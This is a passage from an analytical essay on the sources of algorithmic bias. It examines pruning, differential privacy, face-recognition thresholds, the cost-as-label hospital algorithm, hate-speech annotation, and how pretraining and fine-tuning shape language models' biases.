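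Pruning does not always have this effect. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) reports that developers can remove up to 90% of a model's weights without making it more biased, if they prune across the whole network and then train it further. This weakens the case against pruning itself but strengthens Hooker's general point, because whether compression does harm then depends on how developers carry it out.

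Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a particular person from a trained model. It does so by ensuring that the model would have been about as likely to turn out the same way without that person's data. A randomised training method M has (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one entry, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

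A smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, one person's data can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely.

The usual way to achieve this adds two steps to training. Normally, the software computes a gradient from each example and uses it to decide which way to adjust the model. The private method first clips the gradients, shrinking any that exceed a fixed size, so that no single person has too much influence. It then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients.

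Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, trained a program to classify faces as male or female using 29,500 photographs of people with lighter skin and 500 of people with darker skin. Adding differential privacy reduced its accuracy more for the darker-skinned group. To find out why, they ran quicker experiments on handwritten digits, cutting the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and leaving the other digits alone. A model trained without differential privacy still recognised 97% of 8s. With either of the two parts of differential privacy, clipping or noise, used alone, it recognised 93%. With both, it recognised only 77% of 8s, but 98% of 2s, which were common in the training data.

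Clipping and noise each caused a 4-point drop when used alone, but together they caused a 20-point drop. A batch of 256 training examples contained only two or three 8s, and the model still got many of them wrong, so their gradients were large. These gradients could outweigh the noise if they weren't clipped, and even clipped gradients could slowly improve the model if there was no noise. When both were used, the noise could outweigh the gradients because clipping had shrunk them.

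The 8s were equally rare in all four versions, so the training method caused the extra 20-point loss. But the rarity of the 8s also mattered, because the common digits went through the same clipping and noise and were hardly affected. Either restoring the missing 8s or dropping the privacy steps would probably close most of the gap. In the repair sense of "main driver", the two sources account for almost the same part of the gap, so it would be arbitrary to blame only one.

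### Would balanced data be enough?

Someone who blames bias on the data can use this overlap to reply to Hooker. They can argue that compression and privacy techniques harm rare groups because those groups are rare in the data, and that the same techniques might not harm them if the dataset were balanced. On this view, a model's design only determines how much damage bad data can do.

The reply fits the experiment with 8s well, but rarity does not explain all the results. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also trained a model to classify plants and animals, and it did well on reptiles although it had seen relatively few. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports that in tests on two datasets about people, the smaller group did not always lose more accuracy. In one comparison, men lost more accuracy under private training, even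 though the ordinary model was less accurate for women.

Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, give a theoretical reason. For a simple kind of image-recognition network, they prove an upper bound on each group's error, and the part of it that comes from privacy noise grows in proportion to

m / (ΛγF)

Here m is the size of the network and γ is the group's share of the data. F is the strength of the visual features that identify the group's images, relative to the privacy noise, and Λ reflects how much of each gradient remains after clipping. Two groups that each make up half the data have the same γ, but they are not guaranteed equal errors, because a group with fainter features has a lower F and therefore a higher bound on its error.

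Faint features may themselves be a fault in the data. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that cameras' default settings often expose light skin better than dark skin, so a collection with equal numbers of lighter and darker faces could still contain poorer photographs of the darker ones. Someone who counts this as uneven data can still give that reply. But "uneven data" then includes any difference that makes one group harder for some model to learn, and a developer could not fix it only by balancing the numbers.

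Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, tested the reply more directly by balancing the data. They took subsets with balanced numbers of men and women from two large collections of face photographs, CelebA and VGGFace2, and trained networks with 29 different architectures. An architecture is the arrangement of a network's layers and the operations in each. They also varied the training settings, and completed 355 training runs. Given a photograph of a person, each network had to find another photograph of that person in a large set.

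They measured bias by rank disparity. For each photograph, they counted how many pictures of other people the network judged more similar to it than a picture of the same person. A count of 0 means the network found the right person first. Rank disparity is the difference between two groups' average counts, so if the average is 1 for men and 3 for women, the rank disparity is 2.

The disparity between men and women varied widely between architectures, even though they were trained on the same balanced photographs. The most accurate networks did not reliably have the smallest disparity. Among networks with error rates below 30%, the correlation between error and disparity was only 0.11 on CelebA and 0.29 on VGGFace2. A company that chooses its network for accuracy alone may therefore pick a needlessly biased one.

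Dooley and colleagues then had software search through 729 variants of one of the best architectures, along with different training settings, for networks that were both accurate and fair. On VGGFace2, this reduced the disparity only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.23, with a slightly higher error rate. On CelebA, the best variant had a disparity of 1.96 and an error rate of 3.2%, compared with 4.6 and 11.3% for ArcFace, a standard method. Elsewhere they put ArcFace's error rate on CelebA at 4.35%, which would make the gain in accuracy much smaller. The networks also did better than existing ones on tests by race and age, although the search had considered only sex.

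They also tried to repair the data by deliberately corrupting some labels for the group that the model serves better. This reduced the disparity from 2.18 to 0.03 in one new network, but in another it raised the disparity from 1.96 to 4.50 and nearly quadrupled the error rate. A test on only one of these networks could therefore have led to the opposite conclusion from a test on the other.

This is good evidence against the claim that design matters only when groups differ in size. But it does not support all of Dooley and colleagues' conclusions, such as their claim that biases are "inherent to neural network architectures themselves". Even with equal numbers of men and women, their photographs can still differ in hairstyles, make-up or lighting. They also cite earlier work in which untrained networks with random settings showed similar biases to trained ones. Training data cannot explain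 that result, but the test photographs might, if one group's pictures are harder to match. The safer conclusion is that some architectures handle differences between groups' photographs more evenly than others.

Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor (2025), in *Faces of Fairness*, found a similar spread in bias among models that recognise facial expressions. Two older designs, ResNet and XceptionNet, had the least bias of the seven models they compared. ViT and CLIP, which use the newer transformer design, had the most, though they were often at least as accurate. All four datasets they examined had serious demographic imbalances, so their results do not show what would happen with balanced data. They conclude that developers have to address data and models together.

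### Match thresholds in police searches

Police face recognition works differently from the programs in *Gender Shades*. In a typical search, an officer uploads a picture of an unknown suspect, and the software compares it with a database of known faces. It gives each comparison a similarity score and returns the faces that score above a threshold. If the suspect is not in the database but the software returns someone anyway, that person is a false positive and may be suspected of a crime they had nothing to do with.

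The developer or user chooses the threshold, and that choice can change the bias without any change to the data or the model. Suppose that scores for pairs of different people follow a bell curve, and that the curve for group B is centred one standard deviation higher than the curve for group A. With the threshold three standard deviations above A's average, about 135 of every 100,000 such comparisons in group A give a false match, against 2,275 in group B. Raising the threshold by one standard deviation reduces these to about 3 and 135. The difference between the groups' false match rates has shrunk, but the ratio has risen from about 17 to about 43, so whether the bias has fallen depends on which measure is used. The higher threshold will also miss more people who really are in the database.

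The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-recognition software from many countries. In its 2019 report on 189 algorithms, some were 10 to 100 times more likely to wrongly match photographs of two different people if those people were Black or Asian than if they were white. Algorithms from Asian developers often showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, which NIST took as a sign that more diverse training data might help. This is reasonable evidence that training data contributes to the gap, though developers in different countries may also use different designs. NIST also found that some algorithms had little or no gap when searching a database, and that these were among the most accurate.

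NIST has since begun reporting each algorithm's false matches by age, sex and region of birth as part of its ongoing tests. A police force can therefore compare products before buying one, instead of relying on a seven-year-old average for the whole industry.

In December 2025, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, released tests of the system that UK police use to search their national database. The National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, had searched for people who were not in the database. At a low threshold, the system wrongly returned someone in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 0.4% for Black men but 9.9% for Black women. In November 2026, CaraComp's *AI Facial Recognition Bias* (2026), an article from a seller of face-comparison software, cited the 9.9% figure in discussing London police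 officers' trial of face recognition on their phones.

The Guardian reported that police leaders had already responded to the findings by ordering a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. But the share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Police forces complained that they were losing leads, and the leaders reversed the decision a month later. The data and the model had not changed, so the return to a higher risk for Black and Asian people came from a choice about how to use the system. That choice was not necessarily prejudiced, since some of the lost matches would have been correct, but the people who benefited from the extra leads were not the ones most exposed to the extra mistakes.

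Police inspectors reported in November 2026 that the system was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Some officers uploaded blurred pictures or pictures of several people, and some investigators did not know that a match is a lead, not evidence. Neither problem lies in the training data. A week earlier, the government had announced tougher safeguards and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). If the watchdog can set thresholds, it could reduce false matches immediately, whereas better training photographs or a fairer architecture would help only once the police had a new model.

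## A health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

A widely used hospital algorithm ranked Black patients below white patients who were no sicker, even though its records were accurate and its predictions were about equally good for both groups. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, traced this bias to the label, whereas in the Columbia experiment the label was sound and the sample was skewed. They could do this because they had data that outside researchers rarely get: the algorithm's inputs and predictions, the target it was trained on, and the patients' later health.

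### Why the developers chose cost

The algorithm helped hospitals and insurers choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. These programmes are expensive, so places are limited. Optum, a branch of the insurance company UnitedHealth Group, sold the algorithm in a product called Impact Pro. Tools like it score about 200 million Americans a year, by industry estimates.

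Ideally, a hospital would pick the patients who would benefit most from the programme, but nobody can observe how the same patient would fare both with and without it. Hospitals therefore assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. Need is also hard to measure, so the developers used the total cost of a patient's care in the following year as a proxy. The algorithm predicted this cost from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and past costs, but not race.

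Cost was a reasonable choice in several ways. Sicker people generally need more care, insurers record what they pay for it, and the programmes exist partly to save money. It was also the standard choice. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

A hospital or insurer spends money only when a patient receives care. Jacobs and Wallach's *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) explains that a patient's needs reflect their health, while their costs also reflect their access to care. Everyone in the hospital study had insurance, yet Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Even among patients with the same specific illnesses, the difference was $1,144. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

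Obermeyer and colleagues suggest two kinds of explanation. Poorer patients may struggle to reach a clinic or get time off work, and Black patients are more often poor. Race may also matter directly, through discrimination or distrust. In a trial they cite, researchers randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor, and those who saw a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care.

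### Sicker patients with the same score

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their score was in the top 3%. If a score was lower but above the 55th percentile, the hospital asked the patient's doctor to consider enrolling them.

At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory results and vital signs showed that Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

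The algorithm was biased against Black patients because they were sicker on average, and their share of the patients selected automatically did not fully reflect this. They made up 17.7% of those selected but only about 12% of the sample, so someone who compared just these two percentages might have concluded that the algorithm favoured them.

Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate what share of the selected patients would have been Black without the bias. They compared the white patient just above the threshold with the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

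Darapaneni and colleagues describe this rise as the effect of changing the label from cost to illness, but no retrained algorithm achieved it. The simulation used patients' actual illnesses in the year that the algorithm was trying to predict, which no algorithm can know in advance. For a more realistic estimate, the researchers trained three new models in the same way on two-thirds of their data, changing only the label, and tested them on the remaining third. This table gives the Black share of each model's top 3%, and the percentage of all patients' costs and illnesses that this top group accounted for:

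| Label | Black patients | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1 | 16.5 | 18.7 | 10.5 |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0 | 14.2 | 21.5 | 13.0 |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7 | 12.1 | 18.2 | 14.8 |

Avoidable costs come from emergency visits and hospital stays, which the programmes try to prevent. For a hospital with that aim, predicting avoidable cost made more financial sense than predicting total cost, and it also selected more Black patients. Predicting chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of selected patients compared with predicting total cost, but the share remained far below the simulated 46.5%.

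Doctors' discretion did little to correct the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that enrolled patients at random from those with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score groups would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the company kept the sample, features and training process, but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

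### Why more records would not have helped

The cost predictions were well calibrated for both Black and white patients, meaning that patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

Accurate cost predictions can produce biased estimates of need. Suppose that each chronic condition costs $1,800 a year to treat, but that Black patients cost $1,800 less per year in total than white patients with the same number of conditions. A white patient with four conditions then costs $7,200, and so does a Black patient with five. An algorithm that predicts cost perfectly must give them the same score. In general, if each condition costs a dollars and Black patients cost d dollars less at the same level of illness, Black patients will have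 d/a more conditions than white patients at any given score.

That formula does not include the number of records. With another million patients, an algorithm could learn more precisely that both people cost $7,200, but one would still be sicker than the other. More records might even increase the bias if they helped a poor model detect how much less hospitals spend on Black patients. In Suresh and Guttag's notation, the fault is in t (the label), not s (the sample).

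Adjusting the model to make its cost predictions fairer would not have solved the problem either. *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (2020) tested this approach on data released with the hospital study, and unfairness remained in the other measures of health. Treating health as a hidden quantity that several imperfect measures reflect largely worked.

This makes the case an unusually clear example of label bias. But chronic conditions are an imperfect label, because a patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. According to *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, a 2026 review, recorded diagnoses can reflect clinicians' judgement and limited resources as well as disease. If Black patients' illnesses went undiagnosed more often, the study underestimated the bias, and a model that predicts diagnoses would retain some of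 it.

### A data problem or a developer's mistake?

Researchers disagree about what kind of error this was. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), which proposes ways to profile data for the European Union's AI Act, treats label bias as a form of data bias. *Data over dialogue* (2025), a paper on AI in medicine, places proxy labels in the phase when developers generate and collect data. On this view, labels are part of the training data, so a label that understates one group's needs is bad data.

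Others blame the design. *No computation without representation* (2020) discusses the hospital algorithm under "algorithmic bias" and calls its fault a "problem formulation error". It suggests a more diverse team might have noticed the error. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* puts label bias in the first stage of a project, when developers define the model, and tells them to ask whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs.

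*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives an example that shows the developer's part more clearly. A company looking for good employees defines them as people who are rarely late. If people from immigrant backgrounds are poorer and live further from work, they will score worse, even if they do the job better. This can happen with perfect attendance records, and the company could have chosen to predict something else.

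The paper by Obermeyer and colleagues supports both sides of the debate over whether bad training data is the main cause of bias. They discuss the choice to predict cost as a matter of problem formulation, but they also write that "we must change the data we feed the algorithm", by which they mean the labels.

In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2025) argues that where a bias sits in a system is a separate question from who is responsible for it. The two views can then both be right, since the hospital algorithm's bias can be in its label column and the people who chose that column can be responsible for it. This settles much of the dispute, but people could still disagree about whether the decision to predict cost belongs under problem selection or data collection, which Stinson lists as separate places where bias can enter.

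Responsibility for the bias is also open to dispute. According to the Star Tribune, UnitedHealth said that its model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do". Optum told Healthcare Finance News that the hospital's use of the model was misleading, because cost was meant to be only one of many factors in choosing patients. If so, the hospital was partly at fault, and Suresh and Guttag would call its share of the problem deployment bias. But the manufacturer's defence is weaker if it sold the score for choosing patients, since it could foresee that hospitals would treat cost as need. New York's financial and health regulators wrote to the company that discriminatory results were unlawful in the state "whether intentional or not", Fox 5 NY reported.

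Calling the bias a data problem or a badly formulated problem can lead to different repairs. A company told it has a data problem may collect data on more patients, balance the sample or check its records for mistakes, none of which would have helped here. If it understands "data" to include the label, it will look for a better measure of need. A company told it has formulated the problem badly will first ask what the programme is for, and may then find that it already has a suitable label. This happened with the hospital algorithm, since the manufacturer could build the new index for its existing patients.

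The difference between a data problem and a design problem matters more when no good label exists, as when courts use rearrest as a proxy for crime. People who blame the data will try to measure the outcome better, while those who blame the design may conclude that nobody should build the model.

There is also a practical reason to count labels as data, which is that rules about the quality of training data would then cover the choice of label. A company might otherwise defend that choice as a business decision. But "bad training data" is a misleading description of the hospital case if it suggests that the records were wrong or too few. Judged by how much bias a repair removes, the label was the main driver, since changing it removed 84% of the measured bias. Whether that supports the claim about bad data depends almost entirely on whether the label counts as data.

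### Checking a label before using it

The hospital researchers discovered the bias after the algorithm was already in wide use. More recent work tries to detect a poor label earlier.

Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, propose a method for deciding whether a dataset needs more patients or a different label. They train a small network to compress and reconstruct patients' records, then estimate how much data each group needs from how the network's error falls as the number of records grows. If two groups with the same label need very different amounts, the label may not mean the same thing for both.

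They tried this on 1,024 patients from the hospital study's data, half of them Black and half white. Among patients labelled high-risk by total cost, the groups' results differed by 0.47 on a logarithmic scale, which corresponds to about 39% more data for one group than the other. When the label was chronic conditions, the groups' results showed no statistically significant difference. On chest X-rays, where the main remedy was to collect more data from the right patients, the method reduced bias by 29% to 96.5%, depending on the diagnosis.

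The method would have identified the better label here, but only because someone had already supplied it as an alternative. It also measures only whether the groups resemble each other, so a label that was equally useless as a measure of need for everyone could pass.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a statistical test of whether a model predicts something it should not. The developer names one or more acceptable outcomes and an unacceptable one, such as race, and the model passes only if it predicts every acceptable outcome better than the unacceptable one. In a university admissions example, the model passed for gender but not for race. If a model does not pass, Coston recommends reconsidering how the problem was formulated instead of adjusting the model until its results look fair. But the hospital algorithm might well have passed if its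 developers had named high cost as an acceptable outcome, because it predicted cost well and could underrate Black patients' needs without predicting race well.

Developers increasingly ask language models to help with these decisions. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction programs, partly using synthetic data from the hospital study. They tested for a different error in formulating the problem, which is to ignore the care programme's effect on costs. Patients who joined may have cost less because the programme helped them, so their records do not show what they would have cost without it. A prediction program can avoid this error by, for instance, learning only from patients who did not join.

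Without guidance, none of the 180 health-care responses from older models avoided the error, and only 3 of 150 from newer models did. Another 60 of those 150 mentioned the problem in the explanation but did not fix it in the code. When the request described how the programme affected costs and how the hospital would use the predictions, 99% of the newer models' responses were correct.

Zhang and Coston kept cost as the label, so they did not test whether a language model would flag it as a problem. They cite an Anthropic study in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure their AI agent had been randomly instructed to favour. If an agent suggests cost because the industry has always used it, most analysts may accept the suggestion.

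### Labels that people assign by judgement

Many labels used to train AI systems are opinions, unlike a hospital bill, which is a fact even if it measures illness poorly. For example, to train software that detects abusive posts, companies and researchers pay people, known as annotators, to mark offensive posts. Each annotator's judgement can then bias the labels.

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two large collections of labelled tweets. In both, annotators more often gave toxic labels to tweets in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans but not unique to them. The dialect's correlation with the label "offensive" was 0.42 in one collection, and its correlation with "abusive" was 0.35 in the other. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*,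 trained classifiers on five collections and found racial bias in all of them.

These correlations do not prove that the annotators were biased. The researchers who built the first collection had searched Twitter for terms from a hate speech database, which may have picked out an unusual selection of tweets in the dialect. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets. They showed one group of annotators only the text, told a second group which dialect each tweet was probably in, and asked a third to consider the author's likely race. The share of African American English tweets that annotators judged offensive to someone was 42.5% in the first group, 33.1% in the second and 30.1% in the third.

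All three groups judged the same tweets, so the drop must come from the instructions. About 75% of the annotators were white, and some may have softened their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the lower figures are not necessarily correct. The drop still shows that developers share responsibility for annotators' bias, because they decide what annotators see and are told.

Training then made the bias worse. A model trained on the first collection wrongly flagged 46.3% of the African American English tweets that annotators had considered inoffensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in white-aligned English. These errors added to the bias already in the labels. The model's overall accuracy concealed this, because it matched the annotators' labels on 94.3% of tweets in African American English and 87.5% of those in white-aligned English.

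The repair is also harder than in the hospital case. The manufacturer could replace cost with an index of health for every patient at once, but no existing data records whether a tweet is really offensive. Someone has to judge the tweets again, and the result depends on who does it. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of automated moderation, describes a 2022 study in which annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. *ModelCitizens* (2025), a project that aims to represent the communities that face online abuse, recruited 828 annotators and focused on eight of these communities.

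Another approach is to correct the ratings statistically. A hate-speech collection from the University of California, Berkeley, adjusts its scores for each annotator's general severity. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) analyses 44,813 ratings from that collection and describes how the kinds of wording associated with high hate-speech ratings differ between white and other annotators. An adjustment for general severity cannot remove such differences, because an annotator who is harsh about one dialect and lenient about another may have a normal average.

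## Language models: pretraining text, fine-tuning data and developers' instructions

Language models also learn from people's judgements, but only after training on far more unlabelled text. A biased answer can come from that text, from fine-tuning or from developers' written instructions. In an experiment that swapped the fine-tuning data between two models, the choice of pretrained model affected the results more than the fine-tuning data did. However, the experiment mostly measured errors of reasoning rather than disadvantage to a group.

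### From web pages to a chatbot

Developers begin with pretraining, in which they collect text, mostly from the web, filter it, and adjust the model until it predicts each next word as well as possible. Suppose that in this text "she" follows "the nurse said that" 90 times for every 10 times "he" does. A model that predicts well will give "she" a probability of 0.9.

Fine-tuning turns this predictor into an assistant. Developers usually start with instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests and good answers. People then compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will choose. Further training pushes the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Finally, the developer writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message and that can change its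 answers without retraining.

*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) points out that each training stage could amplify, preserve or reduce a bias. Raters, for example, can correct a bias the model learned from the web or add their own prejudices.

The mathematics of ratings shows why a bias can survive them. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the standard formula for the model that this training aims at:

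π_r(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z_x

Here π_base(y|x) is the probability that the original model gives answer y after prompt x, and r is the reward. β sets how strongly training follows the reward, and Z_x makes the probabilities add up to 1. If raters like "he" and "she" equally, both words get the same reward, so the odds stay at nine to one and the bias remains. To make the odds equal when β is 1, the reward for "he" would have to be higher than the reward for "she" by ln 9, or about 2.2.

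### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Some earlier evidence pointed to fine-tuning as the source of bias. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) tested models for cognitive biases, the systematic reasoning errors that psychologists have found in people. One is belief bias, which is judging an argument's logic by whether its conclusion is believable. On a scale from −1 to 1, Google's T5 model scored −0.03 for belief bias on valid arguments before instruction tuning and 0.50 afterwards.

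But fine-tuning might only bring out something that the model had already learned. To test this, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned each of two pretrained models, T5 and OLMo, on the instruction dataset that developers had used for it and, separately, on the other model's dataset. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which change the order of the examples and some of the starting values, for a total of 12 models.

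They then scored each model on 32 cognitive biases. To test for anchoring, for instance, they asked what share of a budget to allocate, either directly or after asking whether the share would exceed 74%. The score reflects how far the irrelevant number moved the answer. Each model's 32 scores form a list, and the researchers measured how far apart these lists were:

| Models grouped by | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
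|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| Instruction data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| Random assignment | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

Models that shared a pretrained model were 11% closer to each other than to the rest, compared with 4% for models that shared instruction data. By this measure, the pretrained model mattered about three times as much, but it did not explain most of the variation. The silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1, was only 0.104, meaning that the groups overlapped heavily. Some individual biases also changed considerably between seeds.

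Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases. That is reasonable if "main source" means the one that best explains differences between models, but the repair sense is another matter. Before fine-tuning, OLMo scored between 0.00 and 0.04 on three of the biases. After its original fine-tuning it scored −0.13, −0.32 and 0.53. A developer who saw only those figures would blame fine-tuning. (Pretrained models follow instructions poorly, however, so their low scores may partly reflect erratic answers.)

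Both findings can be true if pretraining determines which biases a model is prone to and fine-tuning brings them out. The swap supports this account. T5 and OLMo had originally moved in opposite directions on two biases, and on those two, most of the retrained models kept the direction of their pretrained model, whichever instructions they learned from.

The comparison was also uneven, as in the Columbia experiment. T5 and OLMo differ in architecture and size as well as in text, so "pretraining" here includes several of the developers' design choices. The two instruction datasets differ in content and format, but both teach a model to follow requests. A dataset written to discourage cognitive biases might have had a much larger effect. The researchers also cut one dataset from 15 million examples to 350,000 and used a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation and adjusts fewer numbers.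 They found the same grouping in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned, so this fine-tuning shortcut is less likely to have caused the result.

To separate the effects of pretraining text from those of architecture, researchers would have to pretrain the same design on different collections of text, which Itzhak and colleagues considered too expensive. Their results also provide little evidence about how models treat groups of people. The 32 biases include stereotyping and favouring one's own group, but most, such as anchoring, are not directed at anyone in particular.

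### How many ratings it takes to change a model

Pretraining can still influence a model when developers fine-tune it using people's ratings of its answers. Developers usually build the reward model, which is trained to predict those ratings, from a pretrained language model too, and Christian and colleagues found that it keeps some of the original model's leanings.

Researchers gave ten leading reward models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and compared the scores of possible answers. Reward models built on Google's Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama favoured words about individual goals, such as "freedom" and "success". The original pretrained models differed in the same way. This difference in values does not itself disadvantage a group, but a prejudice could persist from pretraining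 in the same way.

The researchers then trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma, using identical ratings and settings. The gap narrowed at first but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. Larger sets of ratings reduced it further, but largely removing it for these two kinds of value took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both even with that many.

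A large gap remained in another pair of reward models, which a different team trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. This may be because that team's method deliberately preserved more of the original language model. If so, the amount of data needed to correct a leaning depends on how the developer trains the model.

### Political text and political answers

None of these experiments examined what the pretraining text contained. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined its political content in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* They sampled documents from six datasets used to train three open models and had two other language models classify each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The researchers use the term political "stances" rather than "bias" because a stance is not necessarily something to correct.

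| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning (%) | Right-leaning (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining OLMo 3 | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Late pretraining of OLMo 3 | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining Falcon 2 | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pretraining Pythia | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.55 |
| Dolci SFT | Example answers for OLMo 3 | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.28 |
| Dolci DPO | Preferred and rejected answers for OLMo 3 | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.46 |

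Left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 6.28 times as common as right-leaning ones. The true ratios may be higher, because in a test on news articles the classifier missed more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones. The fine-tuning data had the least political content, but that content was the most lopsided.

The researchers next compared stances in the data with stances in the models' answers on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. They calculated a dataset's stance on each issue as

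(supporting documents − opposing documents) / (supporting documents + opposing documents)

A dataset with 80 documents in favour of a policy and 20 against has a stance of 0.6. To measure the models' stances, the study used 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires and collected 2,160 answers to each, varying the wording so that the result would not depend on one phrasing. The correlation between the stances in the data and those in the answers averaged 0.88 across the pairs of models and datasets.

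This correlation is strong, but it is based on only eight issues. For Falcon 2, which also had a correlation of 0.88, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, the correlation was 0.66 and the interval includes zero. A correlation also shows only that two sets of stances rise and fall together. If the data's stances on three issues were 0.8, 0.4 and −0.2, and a model's were 0.4, 0.2 and −0.1, the correlation would be a perfect 1, though the model's stances would be half as strong.

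A bigger difficulty is that the pretraining datasets express similar stances, with an average correlation of 0.96. If Falcon's training text correlates at 0.96 with a second dataset, Falcon's answers must correlate with that dataset at 0.71 or more, even though Falcon never trained on it. The match between a model and its own data is therefore weak evidence that those particular documents shaped its answers. Both could reflect opinions common across the web.

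Ceron and colleagues say that their correlations do not establish a cause. Establishing one would require changing the political mix of the text and retraining the model. At least for OLMo 3, their results do count against the rival explanation that fine-tuning alone made the model lean left. The pretrained version already leaned the same way as the later versions on the eight issues, although its answers were less consistent.

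### What developers change

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, emphasise the developers' role. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. They then asked the same model, in a new conversation, how favourable its description was. This avoids asking a chatbot directly for its opinions, because the answers can change with the wording of the question.

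American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human-rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese. Among the American models, Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with progressive values, and xAI's Grok to people associated with national sovereignty. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled Grok, while Meta's resembled Gemini.

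The title claims more than the evidence supports. Buyl and colleagues did not measure the creators' ideology, and they say they did not try to identify causes. The same model's assessments also changed with the language of the question, which differences in training text could explain. The differences between American models in English are harder to explain that way, but those companies may have chosen different training text as well as different fine-tuning.

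Changes to instructions give clearer evidence of developers' influence. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' requests, according to Biderman and colleagues. The pictures became more varied, but the underlying model kept its bias. Repairing the data would have been difficult. Biderman and colleagues note that matching the training pictures to the real share of women in each profession does not ensure that a generator will show women at that rate, and that no existing training method reliably does.

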